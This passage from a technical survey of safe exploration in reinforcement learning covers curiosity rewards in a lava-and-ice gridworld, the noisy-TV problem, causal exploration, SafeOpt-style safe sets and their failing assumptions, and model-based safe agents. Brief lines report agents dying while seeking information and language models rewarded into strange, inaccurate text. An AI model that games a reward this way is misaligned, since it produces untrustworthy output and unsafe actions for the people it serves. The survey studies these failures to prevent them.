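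Both points apply to the switch. Suppose the robot has a wiring diagram, a simple causal model, showing that the switch feeds an old heater and nothing else. The diagram rules out every world in which a press brings permanent reward, so the robot has no reason to press even once. Weaker knowledge also helps. If the robot knew only that any benefit must appear within five presses, five failures would show that there was none, and it would have a 99.5% chance of surviving them. In either case, the robot's guarantee covers only the worlds that its knowledge allows, rather than all computable environments.

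The robot can't learn this from its own experience of the switch. After three failed presses, everything it has seen fits both the ordinary world and the one in which the fourth press is different. A preference for simple explanations makes the second world less likely. Under AIXI's prior, a world whose shortest program is 20 bits longer has about a millionth of the weight. An asymptotically optimal agent must still test that world because its probability isn't zero, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent may decide that the test isn't worth the risk. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter use the freedom to choose that language to construct their dogmatic prior.

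Knowledge from elsewhere also depends on assumptions. The robot could test similar switches in a fireproof room, but it would have to assume that the warehouse switch works the same way. It could consult records of other people's presses, but these would mislead it, like the relief valve logs, if people pressed only when they could see it was safe. A designer could supply the diagram, but if the diagram omitted a damaged cable, the robot might treat a dangerous switch as harmless.

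A world model can also fail to represent whether an outcome is irreversible. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) constructs two environments in which a risky crossing has the same average predicted result, but only one contains an irreversible outcome. A planner whose model predicts only the average acts the same way in both, so it loses time in at least one, either by taking a needless detour or by risking the irreversible outcome.

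Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that in fully general environments an agent can't guarantee its safety without outside guidance. The original paper proposes Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In narrower settings, assumptions can replace the mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent without a mentor that can decline to act and whose individual mistakes may be arbitrarily harmful. It proves two impossibility results that show why caution is necessary and where it fails. It also gives a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret when the situations the agent meets come from a fixed distribution. Under that assumption, the agent can't steer itself into new kinds of situations, whereas an exploring robot can.

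## Curious agents in a gridworld with lava and ice

An exploring agent's path depends on what it finds rewarding. The destruction theorem covers any agent that explores thoroughly enough to become optimal, so it doesn't show whether one kind of curiosity is more dangerous than another. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) compared several kinds in one small simulated world and counted how often the agent died under each.

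### Novelty, information gain and empowerment

The agents explore without external reward. They compute their own reward using one of three formulas, where z is the current state, a is the action and z′ is the next state.

Novelty is high in states that the agent has rarely visited:

R = −log [N(z) / Σ N(z̃)],

where N(z) is the number of visits to z and the sum runs over all states.

Information gain is the change that the agent expects one more observation to make to its world model:

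R = E[KL(p(Z′ | z, a, ẑ′) ‖ p(Z′ | z, a))].

The agent computes how much its prediction would change after seeing each result ẑ′ that its model allows, then averages the changes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Empowerment is the agent's control over what happens next:

R = max I(Z′; A | z) = max [H(Z′ | z) − H(Z′ | A, z)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The mutual information I is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing among the actions. Empowerment is high where different actions reliably have different results.

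Suppose an agent with three actions has tried each of them 20 times in a plain cell and 20 times in an ice cell. Each cell then accounts for 60 of its 3,000 steps so far. In the plain cell, every action has its intended result. On the ice, an action has its intended result half the time and the result of each other action a quarter of the time. (These slip rates are only an illustration.) In bits, the rewards are:

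| | Plain cell | Ice cell |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Information gain from one more try | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Empowerment | 1.58 | 0.08 |

The plain cell and the ice cell have the same novelty because novelty depends only on the number of visits. The plain cell's empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits because the agent's action determines which of three outcomes occurs. On the ice, 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain after the agent chooses an action, so empowerment is 0.08 bits.

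The information-gain figures assume that only three results are possible and use the weights in Mantiuk and colleagues' model, where one observation counts a hundred times as much as the whole initial guess. After 20 identical results on plain floor, the agent has almost nothing left to learn there, but 20 mixed results on ice leave it unsure of the slip rates, so another try on ice yields about 30 times as much information. This gain falls to about 0.00004 bits after 200 tries. However, the agent needs many more tries on ice than on plain floor to reach the same confidence, and it may slip on each one.

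### The playground and the two agents

The world is a grid with walls, ice and lava, and lava ends the episode. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It starts in the upper right corner and has to leave through a narrow gap between walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area at the bottom right by a short route across the ice or a longer one on firm ground.

The first agent keeps a table of how often it has seen each transition between states, where a state is its position and the direction it faces. It predicts transitions from these counts, plans with the predictions, and always takes the action with the highest estimated return.

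The second agent is DreamerV3, which sees only the pixels of its immediate surroundings. It compresses each image into a latent state and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Averaging over every imagined result would take too much computation here, so Mantiuk and colleagues calculate its information gain after the event:

R = KL(p(z′ | z, a, o′) ‖ p(z′ | z, a)),

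where o′ is the image that the agent then sees. This compares the state the agent infers from the image with the state it had predicted.

Both agents also tried two combined rewards, the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment.

### Discoveries and deaths

The table-based agent explored for 10,000 steps, in five runs for each reward. With information gain alone, it discovered the most states but died often, because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and slipped into the lava. With empowerment alone, it never died, but it also never left its starting state.

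The formulas suggest that this happens because the agent's model predicts the same spread of results for all three actions in a cell it has never visited, so the estimated empowerment there is zero. An agent that seeks only control has no reason to leave a place where it has some for one where it expects none.

The sum of the two rewards produced more discoveries per death than information gain alone. The agent explored most of the world. It had to step on the ice to learn that it couldn't control its movements there, and it avoided the ice afterwards. The comparison used five runs in a single layout, so it suggests that the sum does better but doesn't establish exactly how much better.

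None of these rewards includes a term for harm. The one-step formula gives a cell beside the lava as much empowerment as a cell in the open, because falling in is a third distinct result. Empowerment helped here partly because the ice was both uncontrollable and dangerous. A robot beside a lever that reliably floods a factory would have plenty of control, and the formula does not penalize pulling the lever.

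With DreamerV3, the benefit of combining the rewards was less pronounced, even after a million steps. The agent rewarded for empowerment explored its starting room but did not get through the gap. The agent rewarded for novelty saw fewer new things than with the other rewards, because the latent states kept changing slightly as the model learned, which made familiar places still look new.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained DreamerV3 in four simpler worlds, one for each combination of harmful or harmless and predictable or random, and tested it for ordinary reward in new layouts. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable worlds, and empowerment worked best in random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either part alone. In the random but harmless world, the agent rewarded for information gain rarely reached the goal and instead watched walls that moved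 at random.

### Randomness that stays surprising

DreamerV3's version of the information gain formula explains that last failure. Information gain should fade once the agent has learned the odds, but if the image clearly shows where the agent has ended up, this version reduces to −log p(z′), the surprise at the result. On the ice in the example above, that surprise averages 1.5 bits per try even when the model has the slip rates exactly right. The table-based agent would get about 0.003 bits there, and less with each try.

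Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a nine-room maze and gave a curious agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent's reward was the error in its own predictions, which the random channel changes kept high. The television drastically slowed the agent's progress towards the goal, although some runs eventually reached it.

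The same group proposed a remedy in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). Their agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network that takes the current image as its input. That output depends only on the image, so a coin toss adds no lasting prediction error, but an image unlike earlier ones still produces error. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, this agent averaged 8,152 points. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state averaged 400 and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could not reliably predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary between them.

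Adding empowerment does not always solve the problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once after an unknown delay or never. At the start, the agent can either choose an inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display dark, or keep the display on. The display shows random digits and colours that respond to buttons by a rule the agent already knows, so the agent can learn nothing from it. The best policies for a surprise reward and for empowerment both skip the inspection, and so do those for a reward based on visit counts if the agent plays for at least 64 steps. Empowerment fails here because the buttons influence the digits. It steered Mantiuk and colleagues' agent away from the ice only because the agent's actions have little effect there.

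Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability, a reward for total undiscounted information gain always favours a strictly more informative policy. But in a dangerous world, the most informative policy may be the one that tests the lava.

### What restarts hide

Deaths in these experiments set the agent back only a little, because it returns to the start and keeps everything it has learned. Suppose an agent dies once every 500 steps on average. Over 10,000 steps with restarts, it dies about 20 times, and all its discoveries count. A robot that takes the same risks without restarts has about two chances in a billion of surviving 10,000 steps.

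Discoveries per death can hide this difference. An agent that finds 200 states and dies ten times has the same ratio as one that finds 20 states and dies once. For a machine that can't restart, only the discoveries before its first death matter.

Restarts also affect what the agent learns to avoid. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, without game points or any signal that a game had ended. They write that death is "just another transition" to such an agent, which has reason to avoid it only if what follows is boring. The agents did avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. In Breakout, where the player clears bricks with a ball, losing the last life restores the familiar wall of bricks. One version of the agent scored more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Burda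 and colleagues suggest this may be because game designers lead players from one novelty to the next.

This protection is stronger when the starting area is duller. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of curiosity reward per step in new territory and nothing in old territory, and needs 50 steps to return after a death. A jump that fails 60% of the time but otherwise opens a room worth 200 units is then worthwhile, with an average gain of 80 units against an average loss of 30. If death were permanent and the agent could otherwise expect another 1,000 units, the average loss would be 600, but an agent that learned the value of death in the simulator would still jump.

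An agent that never restarts cannot learn that falling into lava has a boring aftermath. It has never seen what follows the fall, so a reward for novelty or prediction error is high there. The network-distillation agent's behavior fits this, since it was still attracted to danger despite its remedy for noise. Once it had collected the points it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with deadly objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and walking between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and stay in, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and therefore novel.

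### Learning causes by intervening

An agent could avoid some of these deaths if it knew what causes what before it acted. But it often can't learn this from records alone, as with the relief valve logs, so it may have to intervene.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, give a sufficient condition for interventions to determine the causal graph. The condition is that, for every pair of variables joined by an arrow, at least one intervention sets exactly one of the two. This shows the arrow's direction, because setting the cause changes the effect but not the reverse. With ten variables, setting nine of them one at a time covers every pair, though noise may make many repetitions necessary.

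Learning about causes conflicts with avoiding harm here. The condition lets the agent choose which of the two variables joined by an arrow to set, and sometimes setting one of them is harmless. With a relief valve and a burst pipe, however, the agent must either open the valve to see whether the pipe bursts or burst the pipe to see whether the valve moves.

Background knowledge can replace some of these tests. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Efficiency in Task-Agnostic Exploration through Causal Knowledge*, assume that every cause comes one time step before its effect and that the agent observes all the relevant variables. The direction of each arrow is then known in advance, and the agent only has to find out which arrows exist. It still needs varied data, so they give it the reward

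r = (η/2)‖ŝ − s‖² + β(L_before − L_after).

The first term is the model's error in predicting the next state, and the second is how much its error on held-out data fell after training on the new observation. The second term discourages the agent from collecting pure noise, which doesn't improve the model, but the first still draws the agent to wherever the model's predictions are worst.

Yang and colleagues prove that for linear models, knowing the causal graph multiplies the bound on the remaining training error by δᵏ after k steps, where δ is the share of possible arrows that exist. With 30% of the arrows present, the factor after five steps is about 0.002. In a simulated traffic-light task, a controller trained on their world model brought vehicles through the junction in 7.2 seconds on average, against 10.9 seconds with ordinary curiosity. Much of that gain probably comes from the causal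 structure rather than the exploration, because another method that learned a causal graph from randomly collected data took 8.2 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues' agent is curious about the graph itself. Their example is a door that opens when pushed only if it is unlocked, so that an arrow from "push" to "open" exists in one situation and not in another. The agent's reward is

R = Σ H(M̂[i, j]),

where M̂[i, j] is the probability it gives to an arrow from variable i to variable j in the current situation. An arrow it thinks 50% likely contributes 1 bit, and one it thinks 99% likely contributes 0.08. This has an advantage over curiosity about outcomes. After a few slips, the agent would be confident that ice affects its position, and its reward for further tests would fall even though each slip remained unpredictable.

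In a simulated system of ten linked objects, two of them disturbed by noise, the agent predicted unfamiliar states with 63% accuracy. The best rival reached 58%, and a version of the agent without the intervention step reached 48%. Results for the full agent and the best rival varied by 10 percentage points or more between runs, and in some other settings the intervention step made no clear difference.

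In their main experiments, both teams measured prediction accuracy, how well the agents recovered the graph, and performance on later tasks, but not harm. Neither reward formula includes a term for the damage a test might cause. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that interventions have downsides and leave exploration within a limited budget to future work. Limiting the number of tests would not be enough for safety, since one test can do more damage than a thousand others.

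An agent that never tests anything isn't safe either. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a fault called bursting in the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s. These controllers continually estimated a model of the machine they ran. During long stable periods, the input varied too little to determine the model's coefficients, which drifted until the machine suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the varied data the controller needed to correct its model, and the machine settled down again. Small deliberate disturbances might have supplied that data before the machine began to oscillate.

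### Curiosity in larger systems

In larger systems, designers usually add the curiosity reward to the task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the total as r = rᵉ + ηrⁱ, where the weight η can shrink over time. If the curiosity reward persists, the agent may keep exploring what it already understands and settle on a worse policy for the task.

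Two designs from 2026 use similar signals for caution instead. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a high prediction error lowers the level of risk at which a safety mechanism takes over:

τ = τ_max − ρ(C)(τ_max − τ_min),

where C is the error and ρ(C) rescales it. If the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.8 and ρ(C) is 0.9, the mechanism takes over at a risk of 0.26. The same surprise that would attract a curious agent makes this one more careful.

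The second design corrects an agent that underestimates danger by adding an intrinsic cost calculated from a memory of past hazards. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) counts harm during training and reports no constraint violations on a set of simulated movement tasks. Adding a fixed cost was less reliable, as a penalty of 5 produced more violations than a penalty of 3.

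*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that many "curiosity" bonuses for language models reward unusual output rather than learning about the environment. One of its examples is *CDE* (2025), a training method that rewards a model for answers to which the model itself assigns low probability. The method caps this bonus at a fraction of the task reward because the model might otherwise learn to produce strange, inaccurate text.

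*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measured a drawback of this kind. The method normally gives its curiosity bonus for about 20% of the tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. When the researchers extended the bonus to every token in a summarising task, the variety of the summaries hardly changed, but their alignment quality, a score for how well they match human preferences, fell from 0.95 to 0.88. Because this result concerns the quality of text, we can infer little from it about an agent that can delete files or move a robot arm.

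Tests of agents that act on an environment suggest that many explore too little. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed the solution to each task inside the agent's working environment. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, came across the documentation for the solution in 97.54% of runs and used the solution in 0.53%. More time to reason and prompts that encouraged exploration both strongly influenced this behaviour.

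Too little exploration can be harmful. When Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models in the DeepMind gridworlds, the models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one. Neither prompts to explore nor a bonus for more varied actions solved the problem.

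## Enlarging a set of actions known to be safe

The curious agent in the gridworld learned to avoid the ice only by stepping on it. An agent can avoid many such accidents if it starts with a few actions known to be safe and tries a new action only when its measurements so far imply that the new one is safe too. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. SafeOpt relies on an assumption about how quickly safety can change from one action to a similar one, rather than on a causal model of the system it acts on.

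### Working outwards from a safe start

Suppose a pump has speed settings from 1 to 6. Each test of a setting x gives a noisy reading of its safety margin f(x), which must never fall below a threshold h, here 0. Since the agent chooses the settings itself, confounding doesn't arise. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the readings, a statistical model in which similar settings have similar margins. For every setting, the model gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small close to tested settings and larger further away. The algorithm turns these into a lower and an upper bound,

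l(x) = μ(x) − √β σ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x),

where a larger β means more caution. If the estimate is 0.8, the standard deviation 0.1 and √β is 2, the lower bound is 0.6.

SafeOpt also needs a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance between settings. It certifies a setting x′ as safe if, for some setting x that it has already certified,

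l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two settings. This is a form of pessimism, because the rule supposes that the margin at x is as low as the data allow and that it falls from there as steeply as L allows.

Let L be 0.5 and the lower bound on the margin at setting 2.0 be 0.6. Over a distance of 1.2, the margin can fall by at most 0.6, so it stays at or above 0 and every setting up to 3.2 is safe. The agent then tests setting 3.0 and obtains a lower bound of 0.5. That covers a further distance of 1.0, so the safe set extends to 4.0. Progress slows as the margin shrinks. If the lower bound at 4.0 is 0.1, the set grows only to 4.2.

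The upper bounds help decide what to test. Suppose the upper bound at 3.0 was 0.9 before the test there. In the best case, the test would have certified everything up to 4.8, so it could have enlarged the safe set. Testing a setting at 1.5 with an upper bound of 0.7 could certify nothing beyond 2.9. But SafeOpt also looks for the setting with the highest value of f, and 1.5 could still be that setting, since its upper bound is above the best lower bound so far, 0.6. The algorithm tests the setting with the widest gap between its bounds, chosen from all those that could enlarge the set or turn out to be the best.

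Sui and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and, after a finite number of tests, finds a setting whose performance is within ε of the best it can safely reach. The user chooses δ and ε. The best setting SafeOpt can safely reach may not be the best overall. For example, if settings 4.5 to 5.0 were unsafe and the best setting were 5.5, SafeOpt would never reach it, because it can't certify any setting above the unsafe range.

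The tests of SafeOpt used existing records, so its mistakes harmed nobody. One set of records came from electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where bad electrode configurations are often painful. The other contained film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, while an ordinary optimiser's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. In both tests, SafeOpt very rarely fell below the safety threshold, while the ordinary optimiser soon did.

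### Why a moving agent needs a way back

SafeOpt can jump from any certified setting to any other, but a robot has to travel between states and may enter a safe state that it can't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to skiing into a valley that has no lift. They also show that knowing that a way back exists isn't enough. Suppose a robot will have to choose between two exits, one leading home and the other into a trap, and can't tell them apart. A return route certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of taking it.

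Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation shows that requiring an agent to be able to return can also help it learn. A rover explored an area of two square kilometres for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in craters. They measured learning by the fall in entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's height map. With no safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the entropy by 3,214. It reduced the entropy by 7,680 when they required a 98% chance of being able to return, and by 35,975 when they required a 70% chance.

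Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) combined the return requirement with SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a new state only if three conditions hold:

1. The state passes SafeOpt's test, based on the lower bound at a known safe state and the distance from it.
2. The agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
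3. From there, the agent can get back to that set by passing only through states that also pass the test.

Safety generally depends on the whole policy, but SafeMDP can work with sets of states because it assumes that every movement has a single, known result. A return route that exists now will therefore still exist later. Agents that must also learn how their actions move them need further safeguards.

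Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on height data from an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a hill a rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. The rover moved one metre at a time. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the safety limit at 25 degrees, a rise of 47 centimetres per metre. Within 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area the rover could safely reach, and it stayed out of the crater.

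They then tested the method with parts removed. Without the return condition, the rover quickly reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. Driving downhill never breaks the slope limit, so the rover can enter the crater by a series of steps that are each safe. With the return condition but no slope limit, the algorithm treated the crater wall as passable and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. A third version measured wherever uncertainty was highest, whether or not the measurement could enlarge the safe set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

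SafeMDP maps the terrain and does not try to earn reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reports a later Mars simulation in which SafeMDP collected 34% as much reward as a planner that knew the terrain in advance. The paper proposes SNO-MDP, which first explores safely and then pursues reward within the safe set. SNO-MDP collected more reward than SafeMDP in the simulation.

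### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

All these guarantees depend on L and the confidence bounds being right. Suppose the pump's true margin at setting 2.0 is 0.7, but it falls by 1 per unit of speed instead of 0.5, reaching 0 at setting 2.7. The agent, still using L = 0.5, certifies every setting up to 3.2, and when it tests 3.0 the margin is −0.3. The earlier readings may have given no warning of this.

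The confidence bounds cause a less obvious problem. For the proof, Sui and colleagues set

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of tests, γ measures how much t tests could reveal about the function, and B limits the function's "norm". The norm is a single number that is larger for functions that vary more, or more rapidly, than the Gaussian process would suggest. After ten tests with δ = 0.01, even if γ is only 1, the second term alone is about 99,000. The bounds then lie more than 300 standard deviations from the estimate, and an agent that used them would hardly ever certify anything new.

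Programmers therefore use smaller bounds. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proven bounds with a rule of thumb, such as two or three standard deviations, so the proof no longer applies to these implementations. In SafeMDP's Mars test, for example, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, did not use L to certify states, and tuned the model's other parameters to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. A real rover on unfamiliar ground could not be tuned this way safely.

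To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions with a known norm of 10. They ran several versions of SafeOpt and their own alternative, LoSBO, 10,000 times on each function. Some versions of SafeOpt used a tighter proven formula for the bounds, which is usable in practice but still requires a value for B. The final score is 0% for a setting exactly at the safety threshold and 100% for the best setting anywhere.

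| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

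The paper's most striking result, 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000, comes from the worst of the 100 functions. The average across all 100 was about 4%. That is still too high for a method meant to avoid any violation, and nobody can tell beforehand whether a real machine resembles the average function or the worst one.

With the correct norm, no run was unsafe, but almost a third never started. Fiedler and colleagues could supply the correct value only because they had built the functions themselves. They reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer calculate a limit from realistic knowledge of a machine. Guessing high isn't a solution either, since at B = 20 more than two-thirds of the runs never started. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure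 that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on a numerical limit on the norm.

### Proposed repairs

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It certifies x′ if a reading y at some tested setting x satisfies

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible error in a reading. If the pump reads 0.7 at setting 2.0 and E is 0.1, the margin there is at least 0.6, and the safe set again extends to 3.2. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to test, so a bad model can waste tests but can't make them unsafe. If L and E are right, LoSBO never tests an unsafe setting, a stronger promise than SafeOpt's high probability. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it will explore well, though it did in their experiments.

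Those experiments favoured LoSBO in two ways. The researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody could do for an unknown machine. The readings were also accurate to within 0.01. LoSBO's rule uses one reading at a time, so repeated tests can't average out the noise, and a large E would slow it down much more. Even so, an engineer is more likely to know how sharply a machine responds to its controls than to know the function's norm.

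Other researchers try to learn the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does not require knowing it in advance, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. The 2025 paper also argues that LoSBO's two limits are unknown too, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues accept part of this objection, because estimating L from data requires tests that must already be safe. No finite set of readings can rule out a narrow dip between two tested settings, so estimating either number requires a further assumption.

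The newest version of the method for moving agents also relies on L. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance λ. The true values at those points can differ from the value at the centre by at most Lλ, so the error is at most

Lλ + a noise term that shrinks as readings accumulate.

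With L = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.1 always remains. In exchange, the algorithm processes each new reading in a fixed amount of time, whereas a Gaussian process becomes about a thousand times slower with ten times as many readings. On Mars terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a version based on Gaussian processes, with no violations. It keeps SafeMDP's return condition and its assumption that the agent knows where each action leads.

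These methods fail when danger begins abruptly, whatever the value of L. Suppose a floor cell has a safety value of 1 and the lava cell next to it has −1. L must then be at least 2 per cell, so even a perfect reading on the floor lets the agent certify only half a cell in each direction, which is never enough to reach a neighbouring cell. The rule also needs a measure of distance between actions that reflects their effects. Two database commands that differ by one character, for example, can have completely different results. In such cases the agent needs information from elsewhere, perhaps from a mentor whom it asks when a state is unlike those it has encountered.

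### Using a causal graph to find the first safe set

SafeOpt needs someone to supply the first safe settings, but Hammar and colleagues' 5G controller can work them out from a causal graph and monitoring records, using a method they call Causal Online Learning (COL). The graph's variables include traffic, hidden processing conditions, the controller's settings, and performance measures such as delay and power use.

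The researchers drew the graph from their knowledge of the network's configuration. They then tested some of the independences it implies, such as two variables being unrelated once a third is known, and found no significant contradictions. Such tests can miss a weak influence that the graph omits, and they may not detect a reversed arrow, because graphs with some arrows reversed can imply the same independences.

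In the first phase, COL uses the do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting the effect of an intervention in terms of ordinary probabilities. When the rules succeed, the controller can estimate the effect from records without trying the setting. For the effect of a processor allocation c on power use, the graph gives

P(power | do(c)) = Σ P(power | c, c′) P(c′),

where the sum runs over possible previous allocations c′.

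Suppose, for illustration, that power use exceeds its limit in 30% of cases when a high allocation follows another high one, and in 10% when it follows a low one. If settings rarely change, 90% of the high allocations in the records may follow another high one, which would make the recorded rate 28%. But if only half of all previous allocations were high, the formula gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%, so the recorded rate would overstate the risk of a high allocation.

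COL's initial safe region contains every setting whose estimated chance of meeting the service limits is high enough. In the second phase, a Gaussian process starts from the first-phase estimates, and the controller expands the region by repeatedly trying the setting inside it with the most uncertainty per unit of cost. After each trial, the controller keeps only the settings whose estimated chance of success, minus a margin for uncertainty, still meets the requirement. The graph reduces the number of trials by providing a starting region and by lowering the uncertainty about settings that the records cover.

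### What COL guarantees

Hammar and colleagues prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, every setting in the expanded region meets the required success rate. On the test network, they required an 80% success rate with 70% confidence. So there may be a 30% chance that the region includes settings that miss the required rate, and even a setting that meets it can break the service limits in one trial out of five. These risks may be acceptable when a failure briefly delays traffic on a phone network, but not when a relief valve fails.

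They suggest that setting the confidence at 100% would prevent all unsafe trials. But the margin for uncertainty in their formula would then be infinite, so the controller would have no certified settings to try. The proof also assumes that the network's behaviour doesn't change, and it requires a limit on the norm, which Fiedler and colleagues found impossible to obtain in practice. The initial region has no margin, because COL includes a setting there based on its estimate alone.

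### Does the gain come from the causal structure?

The largest difference in the study came from a simulation of servers whose response time had to stay below 50 milliseconds. COL made about 6 unsafe trials before its estimate settled, while two standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, made about 60,000 and 63,000. This comparison provides little evidence about causal graphs, because the two algorithms were searching for a policy that used few resources, whereas COL was mapping the safe region. COL also started with ten observations and a model that generalises between similar settings.

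The simulation program drew the processor and memory allocations at random. Hammar and colleagues derive from the graph that the effect of setting these allocations therefore equals the ordinary conditional probability, so no correction from the do-calculus was needed. Removing the "causal prior", their name for the first-phase estimate, still increased the number of unsafe trials. The increase must come from losing the early observations, because an ordinary regression on the same data would have given the same estimate.

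The test network was more realistic, though software on two servers stood in for the radio links. The researchers estimated that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian would need over 250 hours on it, so they compared COL only with reduced versions of itself. In the first task, the controller had to choose processor allocations for six units while keeping data rates above 5 megabits per second and power use below 95 watts. In the second, a separate task, it had to choose how uneven the load between neighbouring cells could become before one handed a user to the other, while keeping variations in delay below 3.75 milliseconds.

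Removing the rule that confined trials to the certified region led to more unsafe trials, which is direct evidence that the safe set protects the network. The evidence for the causal graph is weaker, because the tenfold gain in traffic steering came from the monitoring records as well as the graph. The researchers varied the load threshold while collecting those records. If they did so without regard to traffic conditions, the records contain little confounding, and an ordinary regression might have produced nearly the same starting estimate.

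A fairer test would give both versions the same records but give the graph to only one. The graph should help most with records from ordinary operation, where engineers give extra processor cores to units that are already busy. High allocations would then coincide with long delays, and a simple regression could make extra cores appear to cause delays. Comparing cases with the same load would correct this error, but comparing cases with the same processor usage could hide part of the benefit of the extra cores. A correct graph shows which comparison to use, which can't be determined from the data alone.

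## Exploring with a learned model and a safe fallback policy

SafeOpt and the 5G controller choose from settings that they can certify as safe one at a time. A walking robot can't easily work this way, because its policy is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, and the harm from one action depends on the actions that follow. Such an agent can instead learn a world model, use it to predict how much harm an exploratory action might lead to, and hand control to a cautious policy when the prediction is too high. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm called SOOPER and proves that it limits average harm during learning.

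### SafeDreamer and ActSafe

*SafeDreamer* (2023) adds a cost limit to a Dreamer-type agent. A random policy collects the first data. The algorithm then trains a world model and two networks that estimate future reward and future cost, and improves the policy on imagined experience. A Lagrangian multiplier sets the penalty for harm, rising when costs exceed the limit and falling when they are below it. Training can therefore produce a policy that stays within the limit. But the random policy does not avoid danger, and the multiplier changes only in response to costs the agent has already incurred.

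*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) lists SafeDreamer among the methods that do not ensure safety during learning. The paper's algorithm starts with a set of policies known to be safe and extends SafeOpt's approach from single settings to whole policies. It takes a policy's cost to be the highest that any plausible world model predicts. It certifies a new policy if the policy is similar enough to a certified one that its worst-case cost can't exceed the limit.

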